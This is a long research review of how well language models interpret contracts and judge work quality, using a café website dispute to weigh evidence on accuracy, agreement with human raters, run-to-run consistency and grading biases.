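When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models scored 63 points above chance with the contract and 43 points above it without. This fits their estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the particular contract.

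The average doesn't show how much the results differed between disputes. In the law firm and bottle disputes, accuracy rose slightly when the contract was removed. In the talent agency dispute, it fell almost to the level of guessing. The models needed the contract there because the deal differed from a normal agency agreement, and it probably helped that one of the remaining sentences was so revealing.

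In another test, Arbel and Hoffman used a model to help rewrite the contracts so that terms favouring one side now favoured the other. They kept the questions and possible answers the same. The models' accuracy was 60%. The models changed many answers to fit the new text, but they kept their original answers too often.

They then replaced multiple choice with a yes-or-no question about who should win. They collected 145 new agreements from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, hid a clause in each, and tested three models. In a first batch of 60 agreements, the models were right 76% of the time from the description of the dispute alone, and adding the contract raised this only to 82%.

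For the hard disputes, meaning those that the other two models mostly got wrong without the contract, reading the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. Arbel and Hoffman take this as evidence that the models use the text, and the size of the improvement supports them. But guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%, so even with the contract, the models did no better than chance when the wrong side looked likely to win. Arbel and Hoffman describe this analysis as exploratory. They also tried to identify hard disputes in advance but couldn't do so reliably, so the café couldn't easily tell whether its own dispute was one of them.

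### Unusual clauses

Three contracts are too few to support a general claim, so Arbel and Hoffman also tested the six models on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. The models chose the right answer 87% of the time, and each scored between 84% and 92%. They probably hadn't memorised the contracts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, and they scored the same on the 112 contracts filed after that as they did overall (91% and 88%).

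Accuracy depended on how standardised the contract was. The models scored 98% on promissory notes, which are written promises to repay money and tend to look alike. They scored 76% on employment agreements and 61% on indemnification terms, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses.

Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market default. The six models were right 94% of the time on clauses that followed the default, but only 60% of the time on clauses that departed from it. For example, all six got it wrong when a licence let the holder pass its rights to anybody without asking the owner. Models wrote the test questions and sorted the clauses, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But accuracy was also 60% on the reversed contracts, which makes the drop more believable.

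A score of 60% is impressive in one respect, because a model that only repeated standard terms would score close to zero on clauses that reverse them. But the models were still wrong two times in five when the parties had deliberately agreed to something unusual.

This matters because unusual terms may be more common in disputes than in contracts generally. The scores imply that just under a fifth of the 119 clauses departed from the default. If half of disputed terms did, the same models would be right about 77% of the time, halfway between 94% and 60%. Nobody knows the real proportion. Arbel and Hoffman see arguments in both directions, since people tend to write down what isn't obvious but also settle the easy disputes without a judge.

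### When models make the same mistake

An obvious precaution is to have a panel of several models judge the same case and a program combine their verdicts. But all six models failed on five of the 119 contracts. If each model had a 13% chance of error on every contract, independently of the others, the chance of all six failing on a given contract would be 0.13⁶, or about one in 200,000.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models always failed together. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.36 to 0.75. Models from competing companies are trained on similar contracts, so they all misread the same unusual clauses. In two of the five shared failures, all six models chose the same wrong answer, as nearly all the runs did with the price of the bottles.

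Agreement among models is still some evidence that they are right. All six chose the correct answer on 87 of the 119 contracts, far more often than all six were wrong. But if the café's contract contains an odd term, consulting five more models may increase confidence in the answer without making it much more likely to be correct.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Arbel and Hoffman can cite 88% accuracy, and critics of legal interpretation by models can cite answers that change with the wording. These results can both be true because the tests measured different things in different models.

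| Test | Models | Type of question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi's rewordings | GPT-4.1 and others, up to 2025 | Contested contract appeals | The same answer whatever the wording |
| Insurance claims | 15 models, 2019 to 2024 | Whether a described loss falls under a term | The same answer in nine formats; agreement with the public |
| Hidden clauses | Six leading models, 2026 | What a missing clause provided | The outcome under the parties' own clause |

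Differences between the models probably explain some of the gap. Results from a small 2024 model are a poor guide to how Claude Opus 4.6 reads a contract, and the follow-up with GPT-5 suggests that reasoning makes answers more consistent.

Newer models haven't removed the problem, though. In the test with 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman asked separately whether one party should win and whether the other should. The models' answers fitted together about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, roughly one in seven, the result depended on which party the question named. Arbel and Hoffman regard this as rare, but a designer who is waiting for $8,000 might not. (Models can also answer differently when the wording stays exactly the same.)

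The type of question matters too. Every hidden clause had a definite answer, even if some of the answer keys were debatable, while lawyers had argued over Choi's disputes all the way to an appeal. If a term really has two reasonable meanings, a model that switches between them may be reflecting the ambiguity. The café could ask the question in several ways and send the case to a person whenever the answers conflict. That would catch some unclear terms, but not mistakes that models make consistently, such as the one about the price of the bottles.

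The three definitions of success aren't interchangeable either. Consistency is necessary, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement with the public is relevant if the contract uses a word in its everyday sense, but misleading if the parties gave it a special meaning. Matching the parties' own clause is the best test for most contracts, because the aim is usually to find out what they agreed. The hidden-clause experiment is therefore the strongest evidence so far that a model can read a commercial contract well. It answers Grimmelmann and colleagues for cases where the parties did agree on something but the evidence of it is missing.

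A model can't recover the parties' agreement on a term if they never reached one. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge this, and give "best efforts" as an example of a term that parties often leave vague because they couldn't agree on anything more precise. "Aesthetically pleasing" may well be another. If the café owner was thinking of calm blue pages and the designer of bold colours, they had no shared meaning for a model to find, and even a confident prediction of what they would have written would only describe what a different owner and designer might have agreed.

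### Finding a clause is different from applying it

Even a perfect score on hidden clauses would leave most of the café's problem unsolved. In the talent agency's contract, for example, the hidden clause took away the agency's commission if its gross negligence had caused the cancellation. A follow-up question asked when the agency would lose its commission, and the right answer was serious misconduct or extreme carelessness. A model that chose this answer had worked out which standard the parties used, but hadn't applied it to any facts.

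The experiment did not test whether models can tell extreme carelessness from the ordinary kind, because the artist's fall had nothing to do with the agency. Somebody would have to make that judgment if, for example, the agency had received two emails about a loose cable on the stage and ignored both, and the artist had then tripped over it. The experiment's descriptions also stated all the facts, so no model had to work out whether the emails arrived or what they were about.

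To run a version of the experiment on the café's contract, researchers would hide the words "conform to the brief and be aesthetically pleasing" and ask a model what the contract required of the site. A good model would probably answer correctly, since contracts for design work often contain similar terms. Its score would be the same whether the designer had delivered a beautiful site or an ugly one, because it would not have seen the site.

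Deciding the insurance claims comes closer to applying a term, because it means judging whether a particular event falls under particular words. But the claims are short, the facts are given, and the disputed terms are words like "accessory" and "internal source". None of the claims requires judging whether a piece of work is good enough.

The experiment does support a narrower use. The café's contract may not say whether the designer gets a chance to fix mistakes, or whether the site has to please the owner or a reasonable customer. Arbel and Hoffman tested gaps of this kind. The rest of the contract may contain clues, such as a schedule with two rounds of revisions, and a model could use them to work out what the contract requires before anyone judges the site.

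A model would be less reliable if the café and the designer used words in their own way. Arbel and Hoffman warn against relying on models for one-off deals between people whose customs differ from the majority's, unless the parties have chosen a model in their contract. In one of their examples, an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disputed whether an engagement for a Passover Seder, the ritual meal, obliged the hotel to hold a second one. Orthodox and Reform practice differ on this, and a model that relied on the written contract and what most people do could easily miss what the cantor took for granted.

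## Do models agree with people about the quality of work?

After a model has worked out what the café's contract requires and inspected the site, it must decide whether the site is good enough. Researchers usually test that decision by asking people to judge the same work and measuring how often the model agrees with them, because they can't check it against a hidden clause. Models now agree closely with people about exam answers but much less about web design, where people also disagree with one another.

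### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which the model and a person give the same verdict. This percentage can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and a model each approve 90 of the same 100 websites. Even if the model picked its 90 at random, the two would agree on about 82 sites, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

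Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two sets of 100 websites can have the same raw agreement and very different kappas.

| | Mostly good sites | Half good, half bad |
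|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 84 | 44 |
| Only the expert approves | 6 | 6 |
| Only the model approves | 6 | 6 |
| Both reject | 4 | 44 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the first set, the model approved six of the ten sites that the expert rejected, so it would be of little use to a café that wanted to catch bad work.

When people give marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report a correlation, which shows whether the model gives higher marks to work that people mark higher. But a model that marks everything one point higher than people do can still have a perfect correlation with their marks while passing work they would fail.

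How often people agree with each other sets the level of agreement to expect from a model. If two experts give the same verdict on 70% of websites, no model can average more than 85% agreement with them, because it has to disagree with at least one of them on the other 30%. A model that agrees with each expert 70% of the time does about as well as a third expert would. A good test therefore measures agreement between the experts as well as between the model and each expert. *PanCanBench* (2026), for example, had two cancer doctors and GPT-5 grade answers to medical questions, and calculated kappa between the doctors and between GPT-5 and each doctor.

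A model's agreement with people on one kind of work is a poor guide to its agreement on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on the 20 evaluation tasks in JUDGE-BENCH and found that agreement varied widely between tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but tests from 2026 still show large differences between tasks.

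### Grading against a list

Models do best when they have a rubric (a list of grading criteria) that leaves little room for argument. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared models with human graders on 1,200 student answers. With a rubric, a Gemini model scored 0.886 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The rubric improved every model's agreement with the graders, though agreement still varied with how much thinking a question demanded.

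*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* reports a similar result from November 2026 for students' written answers in economics and medicine. When the best model replaced one member of a group of human raters, agreement within the group didn't fall on 91 of the 103 criteria. The researchers still recommend checking the model against people for each new task, because the best set-up varied. An agency that builds 300 café sites a year could do that, but a café buying one site would have to rely on somebody else's checks.

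A rubric gives the model the criteria experts care about, which it would otherwise have to infer. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test on financial work, giving the model judge a rubric raised its correlation with expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. That was still far below human graders who used the rubric, whose correlation with the lead expert was 0.965. The comparison may overstate the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions the model used when it had no rubric. But a café owner who commissions a website isn't a web designer either, and might write instructions that are just as unhelpful.

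The closest evidence for the café's booking form comes from *WebDevJudge*, which includes 502 tests of whether a single feature of a web page works. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, was right 75.1% of the time. Most of its mistakes were approvals of broken features, which made up 28% of the features it passed. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates the page, was also right 75.1% of the time, but it rejected 30% of the features that worked, sometimes because it couldn't navigate the page. On the café's site, GPT-4.1 might approve a booking button that does nothing, and UI-TARS-1.5 might reject a working form because it can't find the button. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this.

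A rubric can also leave out what makes work good. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers either to score them with an expert's rubric or to say which of two was better. When lawyers compared documents directly, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The better and worse documents got the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

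Direct comparison may have done better partly because of a preference for length, since the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. The lawyers also agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66.2% of the time. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.375 for direct comparison and 0.200 for rubrics. Both correlations are low, although they are rough figures because each ranking had only three quality levels.

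The café has only one website, so the judge has nothing to compare it with unless the parties supply something, such as the designer's mock-up or an earlier website the owner liked. Even then, the comparison only shows which is better, and both could be too poor to pay for.

### Would a client accept the whole job?

Most paid work is harder to judge than an exam answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, collected tasks from 44 occupations, and the work to be judged included slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. Experts in each occupation compared a professional's work with a model's without knowing which was which, and a typical comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

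The GPT-5 grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The scoring gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The gap is therefore larger than it looks, because the GPT-5 grader's margin above 50% was about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

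Agreement was lower when the grader judged work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own output, which would matter if the café's designer had built the site with the same model that judges it. The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader graded unreliably or couldn't grade at all. Some of these needed internet access, as a website with a live booking service might.

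These experts chose the better of two pieces of work, but the café needs to know whether a single piece is acceptable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) addresses almost exactly this question, using 240 freelance projects with a median price of $200. Each project had a brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work. AI agents attempted the projects, and three human evaluators decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept the result as the commissioned work.

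Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but dropped them because a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. This is a good reason for the café's contract to require that the site be "aesthetically pleasing" as well as conform to the brief.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, mostly because the bad work was easy to reject. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95.1% of the time. Individual evaluators may have accepted rather more than that, since work was accepted only if a majority of the three approved it. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could also declare a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time. Chance would give 33%, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.36.

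People did the evaluation because its designers thought models couldn't yet do it. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described an attempt to automate it with an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's pass mark until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as people had. They then tried the agent on two new models.

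| Work by | People accepted | The judge accepted | Least share of the judge's approvals that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge approved everything people approved, so the true shares could be higher. On that assumption, the judge would agree with people on 88% of GPT-5.5's projects, but an escrow program that relied on the judge would make most of its payments for unacceptable work.

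The share would be smaller for competent human designers, because more of their work deserves approval. The bigger worry for the café is that the pass mark stopped working when the work changed. A developer could tune a judge on last year's websites and find it too lenient with this year's, which look more polished.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because it had the same weaknesses as the agents it was judging. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and AI models are still unreliable at using 3D software. The judge did rank the AI models nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.90, so it could still be useful to someone who only wants to know which one is best.

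### Does the website look good?

The most relevant test of taste is *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, September 2026), in which professional designers scored 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, layout and typography. Three designers scored each page, though the researchers later discarded the scores of seven designers who had given only 1s or only 5s. Twelve models then scored screenshots of the same pages. The scores from the seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correlated with the designers' average scores at 0.50 to 0.57.

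The designers also agreed only modestly with one another, averaging 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Their agreement was lowest for colour, at 0.33. Deng and colleagues' reliability figures imply that one designer's scores would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of three other designers' scores (√(0.37 × 0.64)). By this rough estimate, the leading models rank pages about as well as a single professional does.

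Models seem worse at deciding whether a page is good enough. GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately, gave scores 0.8 points higher than the designers did on average. If the café's contract required at least 3 out of 5, a site that designers would score at 2.5 would typically pass with 3.3. The researchers removed this bias by adjusting GPT-5.4's scores to fit the designers', though this also slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.57 to 0.51. The adjustment required well over a thousand pages that designers had already scored.

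Models can also miss specific faults. Deng and colleagues damaged some of the pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or type, and had two models rescore them. Qwen3.7-Plus gave the same overall score in 83.5% of cases and Qwen3.8-Max in 86.4%. Some of the damage was mild, so a designer might not have changed every score either. But when shown both versions together, Qwen3.8-Max picked out the damaged one with 79.5% accuracy, so it could often detect a difference that hardly affected its scores. Claude Opus 5 did this with 91% accuracy, but it both picked the damaged version and correctly identified and located every fault in only 24.7% of cases.

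The leading models agreed with designers more on web pages for local services, such as cafés, than on most other kinds, and they agreed least on pages for online shops. They also judged layout better than the quality of the text.

*WebDevJudge* also found that models do better when they compare two pieces of work. In its main test, models judged which of two web applications was better, using 654 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. When the models scored each application separately, agreement fell by more than eight percentage points on average.

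A picture of the intended result may help too. In *WebVR* (2026), models and experts judged which of two web pages better matched a video of a target page. Models that saw only video agreed with the experts 79.3% of the time, and models that also had the code agreed more often. The café could get some of this benefit by attaching a mock-up to the contract, since "close to the mock-up" is easier to judge than "pleasing".

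The choice of judge can decide close cases. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to choose between a person's critique of a photograph and a model's. All four ranked critiques by leading models above those by small ones. But whether a weaker model's critiques beat those written by people depended on the judge.

### What would a reasonable person think?

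Courts often ask whether a reasonable café owner would be satisfied, and designers may be the wrong people to answer that. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. It repeated three published experiments, on negligence, consent and contract interpretation, with models in place of people, producing nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

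The models reproduced some patterns in people's judgments that you wouldn't expect from law textbooks. When deciding whether somebody was careless, both people and the models gave more weight to whether others would have acted the same way than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. This suggests that ordinary people lean towards defining reasonable conduct as average conduct, a definition Sheppard feared developers would adopt because it is easy to program.

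Predicting such patterns is easier than deciding a case. A model may correctly predict that people are more critical of unusual websites and still be wrong about how unusual a site can be before most people reject it. The experiments had also been published already, so the models' training data may have included their results. None of the experiments was about whether work was good enough. Arbel suggests a modest use for models, as a kind of dictionary that a judge could consult about what people consider reasonable.

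It may also matter whose judgments the model is predicting. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a newer study of the same question, notes that scholars have argued for decades that judgments of reasonableness differ between demographic groups. If students like the mustard pages and pensioners don't, a café near a university won't learn much from the average opinion of the whole population.

### Is agreement the right test?

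Some researchers object to using model judges at all. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni and colleagues examine four assumptions behind the practice: that models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they work at scale and that they save money. They also borrow from social science the distinction between reliability (getting the same result each time) and validity (measuring the right thing). Grimmelmann and colleagues' imaginary survey about the sun's temperature, for example, would be reliable but not valid.

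Later experiments support part of this criticism. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges in four domains. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only style, and revise it when an edit changes the relevant meaning. The judges scored 0.945 for stability when style changed but only 0.319 for responsiveness when meaning changed. They detected when a claim covered more cases but mostly missed when a claim became more definite. Such a judge might detect a change from "works on iPhones" to "works on all phones" but miss a change from "should work" to "works".

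Agreement between models does not ensure agreement with people. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of rubrics without using human verdicts as a guide, the models agreed more with one another but no more with people.

Defenders of model judges can answer that people also struggle with these tests. The lawyers in the legal experiment barely beat chance when they used a rubric, and the web designers' agreement was only 0.37. Few people would hire a panel of designers for an $8,000 job, so the café's realistic alternative is one human expert with their own tastes. *LLJ Cards* (2026) turns concerns about validity into questions that anyone using a model judge should work through.

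The comparison with people is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection. It is a weaker answer to the worry about validity, because a human expert's peculiar tastes affect only the few cases that expert decides, while a model's could affect thousands of contracts that name it as judge. The objection about cost is also partly right for one-off jobs, where paying people to check the judge could easily cost more than the $50 verdict saves.

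### The café's website, item by item

| Requirement | Closest evidence | What to expect from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Five pages | None needed | An ordinary program can check that they load |
| Supplied logo | *WebVR*: 79% agreement on matching a target page | Good at spotting a different logo; whether white is acceptable depends on the contract |
| Working booking form | *WebDevJudge*: 75% accuracy on single features in 2025 | Unreliable from code alone; someone or something has to make a booking |
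| Conforms to the brief | *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*: no loss of agreement on 91 of 103 criteria | Probably good on each listed item, less so on how much a defect matters |
| Aesthetically pleasing | Deng and colleagues: correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 | Ranks sites about as well as one designer, but may pass too many |

The mistakes in the last row would mostly cost the café money, because both the freelance-work judge and GPT-5.4 were too generous. The parties could raise the pass mark to compensate. But a correction that is right on average will be too harsh for some sites, and a designer could lose the fee for a site that most people would like.

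### What this owner likes

If the contract requires the site to satisfy the owner personally, even a model that agreed perfectly with expert designers could give the wrong verdict. The web applications in *WebDevJudge* came from a public website where people asked for an application, received two and said which they preferred. Two experts later judged 100 of these pairs without a rubric. They agreed with each other 65% of the time, but with the person who made the request only 53% of the time. Excluding ties, the figures were 91% and 77%.

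The researchers suspected that the original preferences reflected personal bias, so they replaced them with experts' verdicts based on a rubric. That makes sense for a test of general quality, and it suits a contract that requires the work to satisfy a reasonable owner. But under a contract that depends on the owner's honest opinion, the discarded preferences would have been the right answers. For example, the father who rejected his daughter's portrait could do so even if other people liked it.

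The fact that most owners like a site is also poor evidence that an owner who rejects it is lying. Suppose 100 owners receive the same site, and 80 like it and 20 don't. All 20 reject it, and so do four of the 80, who only want their money back. A model that called every rejection dishonest because most owners like the site would be wrong about 20 of the 24 rejections.

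## How often does the same case get a different verdict?

A model that agrees with designers about most websites can still reject the café's site on Monday and approve it on Tuesday, even when the files, the brief and the question stay the same and both the café and the designer are honest. With $8,000 at stake, whoever loses will want to know whether a second try would have produced a different verdict.

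### Running the same case again

A language model normally picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned to the possible words. This is called sampling. If a model gives "acceptable" a 60% chance and "unacceptable" 40%, two runs on the same case will give different verdicts 48% of the time.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3) judge the same material three times with identical instructions and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.33 across Llama's runs, 0.63 across DeepSeek's and 0.79 across Qwen's. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The models were less consistent at choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. Even Qwen, the most consistent,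 gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to turn sampling off, so that the model always picks the most probable word. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on the summaries, as well as taking the majority verdict of the three runs. The table shows accuracy against human labels, with equal weight given to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Model | Single run, on average | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
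|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Switching off sampling reportedly lowers agreement with people, but the evidence is weak because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The evidence for a gain from a majority vote is more convincing.

Switching off sampling doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the versions of four models, switched off sampling by setting their "temperature" to zero, and had them judge the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times on Google's cloud service. On one set of questions, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 4.9% of the time. Across models and question sets, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause is that servers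 process many customers' requests together, which slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

The disagreements were concentrated in close cases. Gemini's figures imply that only about 12% of its verdicts on those questions changed at all in ten runs, but within that group two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The model will probably give the same verdict every time if the café's site is clearly good or clearly bad, but a single verdict on a borderline site may be little better than chance.

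Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer models in October 2026 by sending each request twice. In some requests, the models compared answers to everyday questions, from coding to role play. In others, they compared two correct answers to a maths or science question, one clearer than the other.

| Model | Same verdict, everyday questions | Same verdict, maths and science |
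|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.7% | 99.2% |

So the best current models are fairly consistent, but a recent model isn't necessarily consistent. Lukassen and colleagues asked models only which of two answers was better. The café needs to know whether one site is good enough, and a model may be more or less consistent when judging that.

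### Order, length and tone

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. When a model compares two pieces of work, it may favour whichever comes first. The café's judge could do this if it compared the site with a mock-up.

The order of the two answers affects newer models' verdicts much less than it affected older models'. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the same request. For the five models in the table, the swap changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100. For two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it changed 37 and 21 more.

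Length no longer has a consistent effect either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026 and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning. But a model with no general preference for length may still react to padding. When Lukassen and colleagues added filler to the better of two answers, all five 2026 models judged against it noticeably more often, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama preferred expanded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. A designer who attaches a long explanation to the site might therefore do better with one judge and worse with another.

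Emotional tone still affects the verdicts of both the 2026 language models and eight "typed decision models", which are cheaper systems that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by having answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that fall may be justified, because the better answer's main advantage was clarity, which an emotional rewrite can reduce.

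The evidence on confident tone is weaker. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists, among the known faults of model judges, a preference for confident, authoritative writing even when the content is wrong, but it doesn't measure this preference.

### New instructions or a new version

The wording of the grading instructions also affects the verdict, as Choi's reworded contract disputes showed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025), two sets of instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Each model compared a pair of answers to each of ten questions, 20 times under each set. The majority verdict differed between the two sets in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Taking the majority of 20 runs removes much of the random variation, so the wording probably caused most of these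 changes, although the test was small and the models are old.

A new version of the model can have a similar effect. Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, rank the same ten chatbots from the same answers, and the two versions disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs. The newer version was more consistent from run to run on one set of questions and less consistent on another. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google withdrew the older one from its service during the study. The model named in the café and the designer's contract could also be withdrawn.

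### What the mistakes cost

Suppose a platform uses one model to judge 1,000 websites priced at $8,000 each, and 200 of them are defective. The model catches 90% of the defective sites and approves 95% of the sound ones.

The model rejects 180 defective sites and 40 sound ones, so 18% of its rejections are wrong. Designers lose $320,000 in fees because of those wrong rejections. The model also approves 20 defective sites, for which cafés pay $160,000. It is right 94% of the time overall, but the 18% error rate is more relevant to a designer whose site it has rejected.

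That share rises when defects are rarer, even though the model is no worse.

| Defective sites per 1,000 | Defective sites rejected | Sound sites rejected | Wrong rejections | Defective sites paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% | 50 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% | 20 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% | 10 |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 57% | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% | 2 |

When only 20 sites are defective and 980 are sound, the sound sites the model wrongly rejects outnumber the defective ones it catches, so nearly three-quarters of the designers it rejects delivered sound sites.

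How often the model's rejections are right therefore depends on which sites it judges. If it judges only disputed sites, perhaps half will be defective, since owners complain more about bad work, and its rejections will usually be right. If an escrow program sends it every delivery from a group of careful designers, most of its rejections could be wrong.

### Correcting the pass rate

The platform may also want to know how good its designers' work is, but the share of sites the model approves is a biased estimate of the share that are sound. In the example with 200 defective sites, 80% of the sites are sound, but the model approves 760 sound sites and 20 defective ones, a pass rate of 78%. With the same error rates, the pass rate would be too low, at 93.3%, if 98% of the sites were sound, and too high, at 52.5%, if half were.

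Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, show how to correct this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of sound sites, *q*₁ the share of sound sites that the model approves, and *q*₀ the share of defective sites that it rejects. Its approvals consist of sound sites it judged correctly and defective sites it missed, so the pass rate *p* is

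*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the platform, this gives (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80, which is correct.

People have to judge a sample of the same work to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, and a small sample gives imprecise estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model caught 70% of bad answers and approved 90% of good ones. Narrowing the estimate of θ to a range ten percentage points wide took about 200 human-labelled cases.

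The platform could instead use the human labels without the model's verdicts. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For all seven models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected verdicts. On an easier set of questions, however, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts worked better.

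Neither approach helps the café much. With the correction, the platform can estimate that about 40 of its 220 rejections were wrong, but it can't identify which ones.

### Random mistakes and a steady tilt

Some mistakes are random and could affect anyone, and a second run would often reverse them. Others come from bias. The model errs in the same direction every time it sees a certain kind of case, so running the case again won't reveal the problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the models they tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it had a strong position bias. It chose the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons, even though every answer had appeared in both positions.

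Bias in a model's verdicts can favour buyers or sellers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters on work such as learners' essays and chatbot replies. All three models graded lower than people did on six of the seven collections that used graded scales. Such harsh grading would hurt sellers, but the models that judged web pages and freelance projects were too generous.

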